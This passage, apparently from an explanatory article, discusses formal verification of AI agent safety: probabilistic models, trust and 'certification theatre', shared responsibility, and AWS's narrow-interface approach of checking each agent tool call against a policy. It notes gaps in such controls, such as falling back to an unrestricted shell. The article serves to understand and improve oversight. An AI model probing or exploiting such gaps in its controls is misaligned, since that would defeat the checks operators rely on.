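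An inaccurate model can still be safe to use if it errs on the side of caution. The arbitrary-choice model describes a language model very inaccurately, yet proofs that use it still hold. But a model that is too cautious about the physical world can rule out every action. If any number of power lines may fail at any moment, no way of running the grid is safe. Grid operators commonly make the problem solvable by planning for the loss of any single component, but that plan doesn't cover a storm that brings down two lines at once.

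A probabilistic model can avoid this problem by treating a double failure as unlikely instead of impossible. The proof then depends on the probability chosen for that failure. Power line operators can estimate it from maintenance and weather records, but nobody has comparable records for how a persuasive message will affect a million readers. Dickson's objection therefore seems much stronger for some uses of AI than for others, and weakest where engineers already trust their models enough to build from them.

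### Does a proof earn trust?

Salehi Fathabadi (2026) argues in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* that even if the model is accurate and the proof is correct, people may still have no good reason to trust the system. Doctors might distrust a diagnostic program with verified accuracy and fairness because they can't tell how it reached a diagnosis, and hospital managers might hesitate because nobody has settled who is liable for a mistake. If only specialists can read the proof, certification risks becoming what the paper calls "certification theatre", in which a system meets its formal requirements but leaves its users' concerns unanswered.

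The paper also objects to treating trust as an invariant. People should trust a system less after it fails and more after it recovers, so a proof that trust never changes would be a proof of something undesirable. Salehi Fathabadi, who co-wrote the Event-B model of trust between agents described earlier, suggests a temporal rule instead. In simplified form, with G for "always" and F for "eventually", it reads:

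```
G( someone takes in new evidence about the system  →  F their trust changes accordingly )
```

The vehicles in the paper's example revise how much they rely on each other's signals, and an engineer could program them to do so. A verifier could check the rule for human users only against a model of how people respond to evidence, which again raises Dickson's question of whether the model is any good. Other proposed rules require a "comprehensible" explanation for every routing decision, and a fallible person or program would have to judge whether each explanation is comprehensible.

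The paper's most practical concern is responsibility for an outcome, which it proposes dividing among the participants in shares that add up to 1. When two simultaneous refunds exceed the shop's limit, the participants might include the developer who separated the check from the payment, the engineer who modelled them as one step, and the manager who approved the rule. The paper gives no worked method for calculating the shares. It is also a position paper without experiments, so it can't show that its proposals would change how much people trust a system.

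Amazon partly agrees. Bice told Computertrends that safety is a property of a system and trust a property of a relationship. He said AWS shares responsibility for the safety of agents with its customers, with AWS supplying the service and the customer choosing the rules. Under that division, the shop is responsible for a badly chosen refund limit even if Greenlight's language model drafted it.

### Retreating to a narrow interface

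The most effective reply to nearly all these objections is to make a narrower claim. To limit what the refund tool pays out, the shop needs an accurate account of that tool and of the routes by which the agent can reach the money, but no model of its customers or of the language model. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) expresses this idea in its title. Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on policy for agents, co-wrote the announcement of Dogwood. AWS argues on its security blog that the approach can scale only if people find it easier to reason about the policies than about the agent's behaviour.

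A narrow interface also helps with trust, because the people affected can understand the claim. A shop manager who could not assess a proof about a neural network can read "no more than 500 a day", ask whether the day ends at midnight, and decide whether the limit is right. Salehi Fathabadi wants non-specialists to be involved in a similar way, but on a much larger scale.

Agents are useful largely because their interfaces are wide. In announcing Strands Box, AWS notes that agents read files, run shell commands, execute generated code and call other services, and that this freedom makes them useful but also creates the biggest risks. An engineer can sometimes replace a wide interface with a narrower one that allows most of the same tasks. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a tool for running scripts on live systems, for jobs such as reading logs or restarting a service.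 The scripts are written in a small language that can reach the computer only through operations the tool provides, and the tool checks each operation against a policy when a script calls it.

A finite list of operations, each with a stated effect, makes it clear what a proof must cover. But somebody has to write each operation, and an agent that meets an unfamiliar fault may need one that nobody wrote. It then has to call an engineer, who will probably use an ordinary shell, which isn't limited to the listed operations.
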